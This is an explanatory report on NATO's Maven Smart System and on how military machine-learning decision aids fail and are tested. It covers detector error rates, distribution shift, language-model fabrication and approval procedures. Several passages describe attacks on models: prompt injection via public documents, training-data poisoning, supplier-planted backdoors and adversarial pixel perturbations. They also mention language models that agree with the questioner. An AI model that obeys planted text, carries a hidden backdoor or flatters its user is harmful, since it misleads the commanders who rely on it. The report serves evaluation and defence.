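# Safety of AI in Military Command and Decision Support: How NATO and Its Members Test It and Where They Limit It

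## What do military decision-support systems do, and where does machine learning come in?

A military decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Armed forces have used such software for decades, mostly as digital maps, supply databases and message systems. Since the late 2010s they have added machine-learning components, which engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. These components pick out vehicles in satellite images, merge reports from different sensors, rank possible targets, summarise documents and draft plans. Unlike an autonomous weapon, which attacks a target without a person choosing it, a decision-support system only gives advice. Its safety therefore depends both on how often the advice is wrong and on whether the officer who receives it can tell.

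In March 2025, NATO bought a system of this kind, the Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO), made by the American company Palantir. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO's largest exercises, called it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting.

### Command, staff and the NATO bodies

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over assigned forces, together with the staff, procedures and systems that support it. *Intelligence Artificielle pour les centres de commandements et contrôle* (de Oliveira, Samama et al., 2026), a paper from the French defence company Thales, quotes NATO's doctrine for operations, which places that authority in "a properly designated individual". A person must still be responsible for an order, even though software can do much of the work in a headquarters.

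The commander of a large force cannot read every report or work out every timetable, so a staff does this work. Intelligence officers estimate what the adversary has and where. Operations officers follow the current fight, planners look further ahead, and logisticians track fuel, ammunition and transport. Before a major decision, the planners usually prepare several candidate plans, called courses of action, and compare them against how the adversary might respond. The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back to work, and the staff turns the choice into orders. Much of this labour is searching for information. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* describes the traditional method as hours or days of digging through databases that often do not work together.

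Within NATO, Allied Command Operations (ACO) plans and runs operations from SHAPE, the Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe, at Mons in Belgium. Joint force commands in Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk report to SHAPE. Allied Command Transformation (ACT) develops future capabilities and runs experiments. It recently held trials in Latvia, which IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting* describes as experimentation and not procurement. They included a targeting project intended to cut the time between information and decision by more than half. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and delivers software and networks, and the Science and Technology Organization coordinates research by scientists from the member states. In an ordinary purchase, that of DEMETER, a command system for land forces, ACT led the design and validation while NCIA handled technical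 delivery, according to Defence Industry Europe's *NATO and Systematic achieve Initial Operating Capability* (2025). For MSS NATO, SHAPE set up its own small team, Task Force Maven, which works with Palantir's engineers and with developers from NCIA and ACT.

### From a sensor to an order

MSS NATO tracks the positions of Russian units and raises an alarm when they move, according to bb.lv's *ИИ вместо тысяч аналитиков* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a report in the London *Times*. The article's example is roughly that of a Russian airborne regiment starting to move towards the Baltic border. Several steps lie between the first image of such a move and a NATO order, and a machine-learning model can do part of the work at most of them.

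The systems draw on satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals. NCIA's *The Alliance Persistent Surveillance from Space (APSS) programme reaches Initial Operational Capability* describes a separate NATO programme that now also brings national and commercial satellite data into ACO's intelligence work. Armed forces want software to sort the data because there is so much of it. A senior French officer in Boursorama's *IA de défense* put the traffic on the Ukrainian front at ten million intercepts a minute.

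**Detecting objects.** To build a detector, engineers collect thousands of pictures in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around vehicles. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. On a new picture, the model outputs boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the score above which a box appears on an analyst's screen. A threshold of 0.5 shows the analyst more of the real missile launchers than a threshold of 0.9 does, but also many more tractors mislabelled as launchers. A score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90 per cent chance of being right unless testers have checked the scores against known answers on similar images.

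Decision-support systems merge reports from different sensors. Suppose a satellite shows twelve vehicles at 06:00, and an hour later a drone shows nine 20 kilometres further west. The headquarters needs to know whether it faces one column or two. A hand-written test can reject any match that would require an impossible speed, but a truck can easily travel 20 kilometres in an hour, so this match would pass. A trained model can also use vehicle types and spacing to estimate how likely it is that both sensors detected the same column. If the software wrongly merges two columns, the map omits nine vehicles, and if it wrongly splits one, the map shows twenty-one vehicles where there are twelve.

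**Ranking targets.** When the map shows more candidate targets than the force can strike, someone must rank them. In a simple version, the software scores each candidate with a weighted sum, such as *s* = *w*₁ × importance + *w*₂ × urgency + *w*₃ × certainty of location, and sorts by *s*. Officers can set the weights, which makes the ranking a hand-written rule. Engineers can also fit the weights to the targets that earlier staffs chose, but the ranking then reproduces those staffs' habits, including the bad ones. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting among the functions of MSS NATO, and Forsal.pl's *NATO stawia na AI Palantira*, a Polish account of the same *Times* report, adds that the system would support the choice of targets in a conflict. Neither source explains how the system ranks targets.

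**Summarising text.** A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model trained on text to predict what comes next. By repeating that prediction, it can write a summary or answer a question. In a headquarters, the software would typically search the database for relevant passages, then pass them to the model with the officer's question. The search may miss the decisive report, and the model may leave out a word such as "possibly" or add a detail that no report contains.

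**Drafting courses of action.** According to bb.lv, MSS NATO locates the nearest NATO forces, calculates how long a task would take and what it would need, and proposes options. Forsal.pl reports that the system also finds gaps in the defence and recommends unit moves to fill them. Much of this doesn't need machine learning, since driving times and fuel can be calculated from a map. Machine learning comes in when the software has to predict what the adversary will do, or when a language model writes up an option as a plan. Errors from earlier steps carry over into the input, so the system may draft a sound plan to meet a column of twenty-one vehicles that does not exist.

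The commander then chooses, the staff issues the order, and the sensors record what happens next. According to a *Times* account relayed by bb.lv, the software shortens decisions from hours to minutes and lets about 20 operators do analysis that once took some 2,000 specialists. NATO's announcements of the purchase and of the system's status contain no measurements to support these figures. The figures also cover only speed and headcount, and 20 people have far less time to check each detection than 2,000 had.

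### Rules, classifiers and language models

The AI in such a platform is a mixture of three kinds of software, which need different tests.

Software applies a hand-written rule as its author wrote it. Lt. Col. Ash Lubecke, Task Force Maven's chief of AI, gave an example in SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. When a member state supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag the image, and the software then keeps it out of the targeting workflow. Anyone can read such a rule and check it with one tagged image and one untagged image, but it fails when somebody forgets the tag.

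A trained classifier, such as the vehicle detector, has no readable rule inside it. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for commanders from a NATO-affiliated air power centre that does not speak for NATO, stresses that such systems get their abilities from data rather than explicit programming, and that nearly all military AI today consists of narrow tools for single tasks. But the classifier has a fixed list of possible answers, so testers can show it labelled pictures it has not processed before and count how many launchers it missed and how many tractors it wrongly flagged.

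Language models are harder to score. Two correct summaries of the same forty reports may share hardly a sentence, so testers cannot simply compare the output with an answer key, and a model may answer the same question differently the next time. The output also reads like competent staff work whether or not it is true. Defense.info's *Conversational AI and Intent Based Command* (2026) contrasts earlier military AI, which ran mostly "under the hood" of a sensor or a missile-defence system, with conversational models, which give officers briefings, options analyses and risk matrices in the form they already use. An analyst can check a box drawn on a photograph by looking at the photograph, but checking a sentence in a briefing means going back through the sources, which readers will do only if they have time and suspect an error.

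The French Army's Berthier is a language model of this kind, built for staff officers. Officers use it to synthesise information, retrieve operational data and help draft courses of action, while commanders still make the decisions, according to Gen. Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026). France is also developing a wider command system, Arcadia, which Justel called "our response to Maven". According to Boursorama, Arcadia combines data centres and small field servers, a data platform that French military intelligence has used since 2023, and applications that run on top. Deployment should begin at the end of 2027 with messaging and file sharing, and the logistics and targeting applications will come later.

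### What NATO bought, and what "full technical operational capability" means

MSS NATO descends from Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to find objects in surveillance video. That image-recognition tool still exists as a separate product. The Maven Smart System, spun off in 2021, is broader, and US forces have since used it in war. According to Breaking Defense, it brings classified and public sources into one searchable database, where an officer can look up a friendly unit's supplies, targeting data on an adversary, or social-media reports of unrest. Later upgrades added language models.

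NCIA and Palantir completed NATO's purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO had set out the requirement. NCIA calls it one of the fastest procurements in the alliance's history. Neither side disclosed the price. Some allies object to relying on one American supplier, although Palantir says in UA.News' *Palantir says it cannot shut down Maven for NATO headquarters* that it cannot switch the system off remotely. Users see a map interface and a growing set of applications. In June 2026 Col. Arnel David, the American officer who directs Task Force Maven, told a conference that his team had connected 15 systems and that users had built just under 50 applications, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). He later told SIGNAL Media that the system had more than 10,000 users.

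The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a reprinted SHAPE press release, reports that MSS NATO reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026. Four days later, the acting chief operating officer of NCIA, which delivered the system, wrote to SHAPE's vice chief of staff that it had met that standard and all the requirements of ACO, which ordered it. The letter has some value because it implies that there is a list of requirements and that people checked the system against it. But the release doesn't include the list, give any error rates, or state which tasks the models may perform.

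The release does mention extensive testing, including in exercises. Maj. Gen. Ruprecht von Butler, who commands the Joint Warfare Centre, said that in STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 NATO tested functions that "automated scripting and opposition forces responses". Those are tasks for exercise staff. Allied Command Transformation also uses AI to generate storylines and events for training. A system that writes excellent exercise scripts could still miscount vehicles, so these examples provide little evidence of how well AI advises commanders.

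Another reason to read the status narrowly is that it belongs to a platform whose contents keep changing. According to the release, MSS NATO can support any AI model, including those of France's Mistral AI and America's Meta, and more will follow. David expects hundreds of people across the alliance to be building applications by the end of 2026. A letter written in June is no evidence about a model connected in September. To assess that model, testers need a defined use case, meaning the stated task, users and conditions for which they have tested and approved a system, and they need to assess the system again when the model or task changes.

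Press accounts have blurred NATO's wording. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) and SIGNAL Media both dropped the word "technical", while Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, dated 30 November 2026, says the system reached "initial operating capability" earlier in the year. The missing word probably matters, because NCIA treated technical and operational readiness as separate pillars when it reported on the satellite programme. On that pattern, the June milestone covers working software and connections more than staffs' ability to use them. On that ability, Vice Adm. James Morley, deputy commander of the joint force command in Norfolk, told Janes (2026) in March: "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us."

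### Safety and security

Alongside the June milestone, NATO's Security Accreditation Board cleared MSS NATO to run on the alliance's classified network. David described the result as "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything". Security accreditation is formal permission to run a system on a classified network, based on factors such as who can access the data and how well the network resists intruders. It does not cover whether the detector's boxes or the language model's summaries are correct.

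Safety concerns harm from error or misuse, such as when a detector labels a school bus as a launcher or a planner picks targets with a tool its makers tested only for logistics. Security concerns harm from attack. They overlap when an adversary causes the error. An inflatable launcher in a field may be enough to fool a detector without any network intrusion, and the accredited network will still carry the false detection to headquarters. An adversary can also plant an instruction in a public document, and a language model that later processes the document may follow it. Testers who look only for accidental errors will miss such cases, as will security staff who look only for intruders.

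Some safeguards, such as the "not for targeting" tag, both uphold the conditions a member state attached to its data and stop a tired analyst from using the data for targeting by mistake. Lubecke describes such protections as cryptographically bound to the data object, so they stay with the image as it moves between systems. A language model's summary of that image and thirty other reports is a new object, so somebody has to decide which of the sources' restrictions apply to it.

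## Why can a model that tests well fail in a headquarters?

A test score measures how a model performed on one set of labelled examples that engineers held back from its training. If it labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly, its accuracy is 95 per cent. That accuracy will hold in a headquarters only if the pictures arriving there resemble the test pictures, and war changes the pictures that arrive. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) traces the resulting failures to the way machine learning works. Most of its account holds up, but it gives little idea of how often models fail, and some failures in a headquarters can happen even when the model makes no mistake.

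### Outside the training data

Training a model is a form of curve fitting. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with eleven points scattered close to the parabola *y* = *x*². A program adjusts a curve until it passes near all eleven. The fitted curve nearly matches the parabola where the points are close together. But no points constrain it in the wide gap between the eighth and ninth, so a very flexible model, such as a deep neural network, could swing far above or below the true value there. The model still returns a value for any input in the gap, in the same format as its other answers.

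An image classifier does the same with thousands of pixel values in place of a single *x*. Many classifiers also spread a total score of 1 over a fixed list of labels. If the list contains only tanks, trucks and launchers, the model has to label a combine harvester as one of the three, and it may well give "launcher" a score of 0.97. That score reflects how much better "launcher" fits than "tank" or "truck", not whether the picture resembles anything in the training data.

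Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Project Maven, the American programme from which MSS NATO descends, had this problem repeatedly. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the programme in 2026, told The Wire China that the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions but fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise tanks and failed on objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent.

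The scores recovered after the Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes engineers retraining algorithms overnight. But the team could only train on images of the column once it was on the road, so a force that counts on such a model in the first days of a war may have to do without it then.

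Unlike snow or jungle, an adversary reacts to the detector by repainting vehicles, covering them or fielding a new variant. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from imagery, points out that targeting often requires telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Models trained on a fixed set of images for such work, she writes, can quickly become obsolete. Security classification rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures freeze a model while conditions change. Pierson considers computer vision a mature technology and blames institutions for its slow adoption, but her case still depends on constant retraining.

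The same picture can also come to mean something different over time. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a system that ranks targets using patterns from earlier conflicts. It gives a site a high score because the site looks like places that once hosted hostile activity, but civilians have since started using such sites for their own logistics. In their other hypothetical case, a system flags unusual events, and an adversary changes its movements slightly every week. No single week deviates enough to trigger an alert, though an experienced analyst might start to worry.

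### Two calculations

Even without any shift, a good test score can lead a staff badly astray. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that inspects large items by dividing the picture of each one into patches, sometimes as many as 30. The model is right on 95 per cent of patches. The chance that it gets all 30 right is 0.95³⁰, or about 21.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 78.5 per cent.

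The same would be true of a satellite scene that software cuts into 30 tiles.

This multiplication assumes independent errors, meaning that a mistake on one patch does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Stadelmann and colleagues do not state the assumption, and it will often be false for military imagery, since snow or haze usually covers the whole scene. In the extreme case, either all 30 patches fail together or none do, and the chance of an error somewhere in the scene drops to 5 per cent. The average number of errors per scene is still 30 × 0.05 = 1.5, but the staff gets more scenes with no errors and a few in which every patch is wrong. Those few scenes can be harder to handle than scattered mistakes, because the agreement among 30 patches looks like confirmation.

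By the paper's own numbers, the system processes about one item in five without an error, so the paper's conclusion that one should expect a wrong overall result from every use is too strong. A single misclassified patch also makes the overall result wrong only under some decision rules. If the software rejects an item whenever any patch looks defective, one false detection is enough to cause a rejection. If it requires several neighbouring patches to agree, one false detection usually isn't enough, but the software will then miss small defects.

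The second calculation concerns rare objects. Suppose a detector searches a region containing 100,000 objects, of which 200 are missile launchers. It raises an alarm for 95 per cent of the launchers (its sensitivity) and correctly raises none for 95 per cent of the other objects (its specificity).

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Other objects | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |
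| Total | 5,180 | 94,820 | 100,000 |

Only 190 of the 5,180 alarms (3.7 per cent) are right. An officer who hears "95 per cent accurate" and assumes each alarm is 95 per cent likely to be right overestimates the chance by a factor of about 26. Spending one minute checking each alarm would take 86 hours of work, or more than four hours for each member of a team of 20.

The same detector's alarms are far more reliable where launchers are common. At a suspected missile base with 200 launchers among 1,000 objects, it would again find 190 of them but raise only 40 false alarms, so 83 per cent of its alarms would be right. Testers who measured that percentage at such a base would greatly overestimate it for the surrounding countryside. For most alarms in the wider region to be right, the detector would need much higher specificity. At 99.9 per cent, it would raise about 100 false alarms there,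 and roughly two alarms in three would be right.

### Maven's 60 per cent

People often quote a figure of about 60 per cent for Maven's object recognition. It appears in York (2024), *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, a Kyiv Independent article from April of that year. York credits Bloomberg with the finding that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was closer to 60 per cent and fell to 30 per cent in snow. The likely origin is Manson's 2024 Bloomberg feature, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. The figure is therefore more than two years old, and it describes American models, not MSS NATO. York's account also leaves out false alarms. The comparison with soldiers deserves some caution, since Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test accuracy partly because it had no human baseline.

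Older figures for Project Maven's accuracy seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a claim that the first algorithm reached about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Both could be true, but we don't know what the 80 per cent measured. If it was the share of vehicles in a video that the algorithm found, there could still have been more false detections than correct ones if vehicles were rare, as in the launcher example.

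The 60 per cent figure is best read as history, but no newer official accuracy figure seems to be public. NGA took on producing Maven's computer-vision models after the Pentagon divided up the programme in 2022, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the models as working "with high accuracy". In Defense One (2025), the agency's director reported that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent, but this measures speed, not accuracy. According to Manson's most recent account, after a large effort to collect images of Chinese ships, which began in 2023, the team could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that recognised a Chinese destroyer. But she told The Wire China that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to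 be".

### Bad input and deception

A detector can correctly identify a target in an image that is already out of date. If a satellite photographs a launcher at 06:00 and it then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour, it may be 120 kilometres away by 09:00, while the map still shows its old position. Software can fade or delete old detections, but only if every transfer between systems preserves the time of the photograph. Sensors also degrade. According to Manson, some of the naval models process video from vessels with a single camera, and one drop of sea spray can stop them from tracking a target.

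An adversary can produce similar effects on purpose by changing what the sensors record or by planting false examples in the data engineers use to train the next version. Stadelmann and colleagues consider open sources especially exposed because they are easy to manipulate. Retraining on fresh data corrects for distribution shift, but engineers who retrain a model overnight have little time to check where the data came from. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues reviewed the published defences against such attacks in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* but did not verify in practice that they work.

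A staff may not recognise an attack on its AI system. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, warns that foreign interference in complex AI-enabled systems is hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault. A sudden run of false detections could be caused by snow, a broken sensor or an enemy operation, and each calls for a different response.

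### Plausible text

Engineers train language models to produce likely text, which is sometimes false. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a "reasoning" model that was told a surgeon was a boy's father and then asked how the surgeon was related to the boy. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. A well-known riddle that tests whether people assume surgeons are men has almost the same wording, but doesn't say that the surgeon is the father. The internet contains many copies of the riddle, nearly all with the answer "mother", and the model followed that pattern instead of the wording of the question.

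The same problem could occur when a model summarizes a report that matches a hundred earlier ones except for one detail, such as a brigade that has moved to the border without its ammunition. A summary that follows the usual pattern will drop "without". A model can fabricate information for a similar reason. If an officer asks for a battalion's strength and no report gives it, the model may still supply a number, because texts of this kind normally contain one.

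A model can answer the same question inconsistently because it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that after "The regiment" the model gives "has" a probability of 0.6 and "may" 0.3. One officer may then read that the regiment has moved, while another who asked the same question reads that it may have moved. Engineers can switch off the random draw so that the same input should produce the same text, but a slightly different question may still get a different answer. Manson also told Bateman that such models tend to agree with the questioner. An officer who asks why the regiment is preparing to attack may therefore get reasons for an attack even if nobody has established that the regiment is preparing one.

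One safeguard is to have the model check its answer before anyone reads it. In a radio interview (Burnett and Kelly, 2026), Manson relayed a claim that such errors can be limited "rather well" and added that this needs continual testing. Self-checking should catch some careless slips, but it is less likely to catch an error like the one about the surgeon, because the check relies on the same training as the answer.

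### What the usual repairs leave

Calibration adjusts a model's scores so that, on average, they match how often its detections are right. Testers collect the detections that scored about 0.9, count how many were right, and adjust the scale if the share was, say, only 70 per cent. On similar images, an officer can then read 0.9 as a nine in ten chance that the detection is right. But the adjustment depends on how common the objects are. In the launcher example, an average alarm should score about 0.04 in the wider region and 0.83 at the missile base, so a scale fitted at the base would produce scores that are far too high elsewhere. Snow or new camouflage can also make the scale inaccurate. Even on similar images, calibration does not help the officer identify which of the detections that scored 0.9 are wrong.

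An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs the software combines, often by a vote. This helps a great deal if the models make different mistakes. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates, but unrelated errors, checks all 5,180 alarms in the launcher example. About 250 of the 4,990 false alarms and 180 of the true ones would remain, raising the share of correct alarms from under 4 per cent to 42 per cent. But if both models were trained on the same desert footage, both will probably fail in the snow, and their agreement will look like evidence that they are right.

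Engineers can also add software that compares each new input with the training data and warns when the two differ too much. It would probably have flagged the first snow-covered tanks in Ukraine, and an analyst could then have ignored the model's score and looked at the picture. It would not flag the civilian site that looks just like an old hostile one, or a good decoy, because both resemble the training data. Setting the warning threshold also involves a trade-off, since a sensitive one will flag a large share of ordinary images in a war where much is new.

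According to Stadelmann and colleagues, these methods often need a lot of extra computing power and specialist knowledge, and many existing commercial systems do not include them.

### How much follows from statistics?

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that such repairs do not remove the cause of the failures, which is the statistical nature of machine learning. Part of this is hard to dispute, because a model trained on examples has to extrapolate beyond them, and no finite test can show that it will always do so correctly. That applies to a model from 2026 as much as to one from 2017.

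However, the claim does not include a failure rate, which matters greatly to a commander. If accuracy per patch rises from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of at least one error among 30 independent patches falls from 78.5 to 26 per cent. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it is 3 per cent. The surgeon example is weak evidence about the present rate because it comes from a 2025 publication, the paper does not name the model, and language models have improved quickly since then. The paper also accepts that AI can match or exceed people on average. For military systems, the public evidence from 2026 consists largely of Pierson's judgement that computer vision is mature and Manson's report that the ship detectors still disappoint. Neither provides an error rate, so the paper's claim holds as a description of the kinds of failure to expect, but this evidence does not show how often current systems fail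 in those ways.

The word "stochastic" in the paper's title can also mislead, because a trained detector normally returns the same boxes every time it processes the same image. Its mistakes are repeatable, so an adversary who finds a camouflage pattern that works can use it again. By the Bloomberg figures, the soldiers got 16 per cent of the tanks wrong, but analysts with different training will often misread different images, while a shared model will make the same mistake in every headquarters that runs it. For an alliance that wants 32 members to share one system, these shared errors are probably a more serious worry than the average error rate.

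### When an exercise looks like an attack

Reports can lose their provenance, the record of where they came from, for reasons that have little to do with statistics. This happened without machine learning on 9 November 1979, when someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, and American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes, and the aircraft returned. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts the episode from an American diplomatic report of the time.

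The article then describes a hypothetical chain of events in which AI assistants could produce a similar error today. An exercise planner invents a missile strike. One assistant summarises the event, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background and proposes an urgent response. At one of these steps, the exercise label is lost. The officer at the end has three documents that agree, but all three come from one invented event. Each assistant may have done its own task perfectly. Neither NATO nor the US Army has reported an AI-caused breach in the recent exercises that the article discusses. However, NATO already uses AI to write exercise material, and a summary does not automatically keep the tags on its sources.

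The repetition is dangerous because it can make a strike seem much more likely than the evidence supports. Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a strike at 10 per cent, and a report of this kind is four times as likely to appear if the strike happened as if it did not. One report raises the chance to 31 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 88 per cent. If all three restate the same exercise event, they are not evidence of a strike, and the chance should remain at 10 per cent.

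Lost labels become more serious when software can act as well as write. If an assistant in an exercise has access to live messaging or operational accounts, a mistake or a planted instruction can take effect outside the exercise. The receiving system has to reject the request, because writing "exercise only" in the assistant's instructions does not prevent this. Eurasia Review therefore recommends that exercise accounts carry no operational permissions by default, and that any exceptions list the approved effects and expire at a set time.

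The article also proposes testing the boundary by deliberately trying to breach it. Exercise directors would strip the label from a fictional report, replay an old briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected live system. They would then record what the software blocked, what reached a person and how quickly the staff regained control. The controls would restrict only what an exercise product can authorise, so the scenario could stay as demanding as before, despite the objection that so many controls would make exercises slow and artificial. NATO's revised AI strategy emphasises traceability but does not prescribe a test of this kind.

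## How do armed forces test and approve a machine-learning component?

Before armed forces field a machine-learning component, they put it through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that the component meets its written specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose when its users work with it. This section uses the example of a detector that marks possible missile launchers in satellite images for an analyst. NATO members share no compulsory sequence of steps, but most of the steps below appear in the British defence ministry's rules or in a test method from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory.

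A test result helps a headquarters only if it supports a conclusion about how the component will perform in use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, split this reasoning into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For example, the claim might be that a detector will find nine launchers in ten next January, and the evidence that it scored 90 per cent on 1,000 summer images. The connecting argument would be that January images will look enough like summer ones, which fails in northern Europe.

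### The task and the data

Testing and approval start with a defined use case. The detector's could be to mark possible launchers in daytime images of northern Europe, in all seasons, for analysts who check every mark before it goes on the map. The buyer then sets numerical requirements, such as finding at least 90 per cent of launchers with no more than two false marks per image. A requirement for "high accuracy" would be useless because no test could show that the detector had failed to meet it.

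The required numbers depend on how people will use the output. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually called JSP 936, requires confidence in a system to be in proportion to how much people rely on it. If an analyst uses the detector only to decide where to look first, a missed launcher causes some delay. If the staff treats an unmarked area as clear and sends a battalion there, the same miss can get people killed. Testers can show that a detector meets the 90 per cent requirement, but they cannot show that the requirement itself is right.

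Defence buyers also rate new equipment by technology readiness level, a nine-step scale from basic principles to a system proven in operation. According to *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), the scale was designed mainly for hardware and emphasises technical integration. A detector could therefore reach a high level because it runs smoothly on the final network, even if it still mistakes tractors for launchers.

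The data review comes next. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes the Sandia method, in which a team independent of both the developers and the mission staff does the assessment, so that nobody risks their career or a working relationship by reporting a bad result. The team inspects the training and evaluation data, compares them with samples from the place where the system will run, and reads the source code. If it has the access, it also retrains the model, which would expose a score that the developers got by luck.

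For the launcher detector, the comparison could be as simple as a table of image counts by season, sensor, vehicle type and camouflage. A zero under "launchers in snow" would expose the gap before anyone paid for a field trial. The review cannot reveal what an adversary will build next year, and it depends on the supplier's cooperation. Janssens and Middeldorp (2026), in *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, describe a hypothetical army that buys radar software to detect small drones. The software meets the contract's requirement of 85 per cent accuracy. After the purchase, the army asks how the manufacturer developed and tested the model, but the manufacturer refuses to say, citing trade secrets. All the training data came from clear weather over dry ground. During a hailstorm the system triggers too early, the commander responds at the wrong moment,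 and the base is destroyed. The army could have made access to the data a condition of the contract.

### Held-out tests

Testers then run the detector on labelled images that the developers have not used. If near-identical images appear in both the training and test sets, the test partly measures memorisation. This can happen when a satellite photographs the same parked launcher five times in a minute, and three of the pictures go into training and two into the test. Splitting the images by place and date avoids most of this overlap.

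An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the test set contains 900 launchers in the open and 100 under camouflage nets. The detector finds 95 per cent of the launchers in the open and 45 per cent of those under nets. That is 900 out of 1,000 overall, so it meets the 90 per cent requirement, but in a war most launchers would be under nets. If testers report the results for each condition separately, the buyer can see the weakness.

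A held-out test shows how one version of the detector, at one threshold, performed on one set of images. Smith and colleagues point out that someone can change a threshold in a configuration file without changing the model. The approval therefore has to record the settings as well as the model, or the headquarters may run a configuration that nobody tested.

### Measuring robustness

Robustness can be tested only once someone states what may change and how much loss of performance is tolerable. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) examines this problem in the European Union's AI Act, which does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The paper builds on a scheme by Freiesleben and Grote with four parts: what should stay stable, what varies, over what range, and with what tolerance. For the detector, a testable requirement might be that the share of launchers found falls by no more than five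 percentage points when cloud covers up to 30 per cent of the image.

NATO researchers studied the robustness of military machine learning when it still consisted mostly of classifiers. *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* (de Marchi, Sharp and colleagues, 2021), which won the best-paper award at a NATO symposium, examines whether a supplier could train a missile detector to ignore one type of missile without the buyer being able to find out. Engineers call such a hidden flaw a backdoor. A test on held-out data will reveal it only if the data include that type of missile, and the model may be too large for anyone to find the flaw by inspecting it. The paper therefore considers, in addition to test scores, how suppliers document training and how a force could later verify that a decision was correct given the information available at the time.

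Testers have long used a small set of measures for deliberate attacks on a finished classifier. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) lists three that are still widely used.

The *attack success rate* is usually the share of correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. Suppose the detector finds 900 of 1,000 launchers. Testers then use a program to search for small pixel changes that might hide each of the 900, and the detector misses 360 of them. The attack success rate is 360/900, or 40 per cent, and the detector now finds 54 per cent of the 1,000 launchers.

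That figure applies to one strength of attack. Testers can limit the size of the change δ that an attacker adds to an image, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for example by capping how much any single pixel's value may change. A *security evaluation curve* plots accuracy against the limit ε. Two detectors may both fall to 54 per cent accuracy at the highest limit tested, even if one scored 85 per cent at half that limit and the other scored 60.

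Testers measure *accuracy under distribution shift* without an attacker, by collecting images from a different season, region or sensor and reporting how far the score drops. Of the three, this comes closest to the failures Project Maven had in snow and jungle, but it covers only the shifts the testers thought of.

Some methods prove that no change to an image's pixels smaller than a certain size, ε, can alter the classifier's answer. This proof is useful, but an enemy can use a camouflage net or an inflatable decoy to change the pixels by more than ε.

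The measures also depend on how good the testers' attack is. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flawed robustness evaluations can create a false sense of security. If the testers' program fools the detector 40 per cent of the time and a better one would do so 90 per cent of the time, the lower figure mostly reflects a weak attack. The paper offers AttackBench, a common protocol for finding the attack programs that come closest to a model's true worst case. A buyer should ask which attack produced the score.

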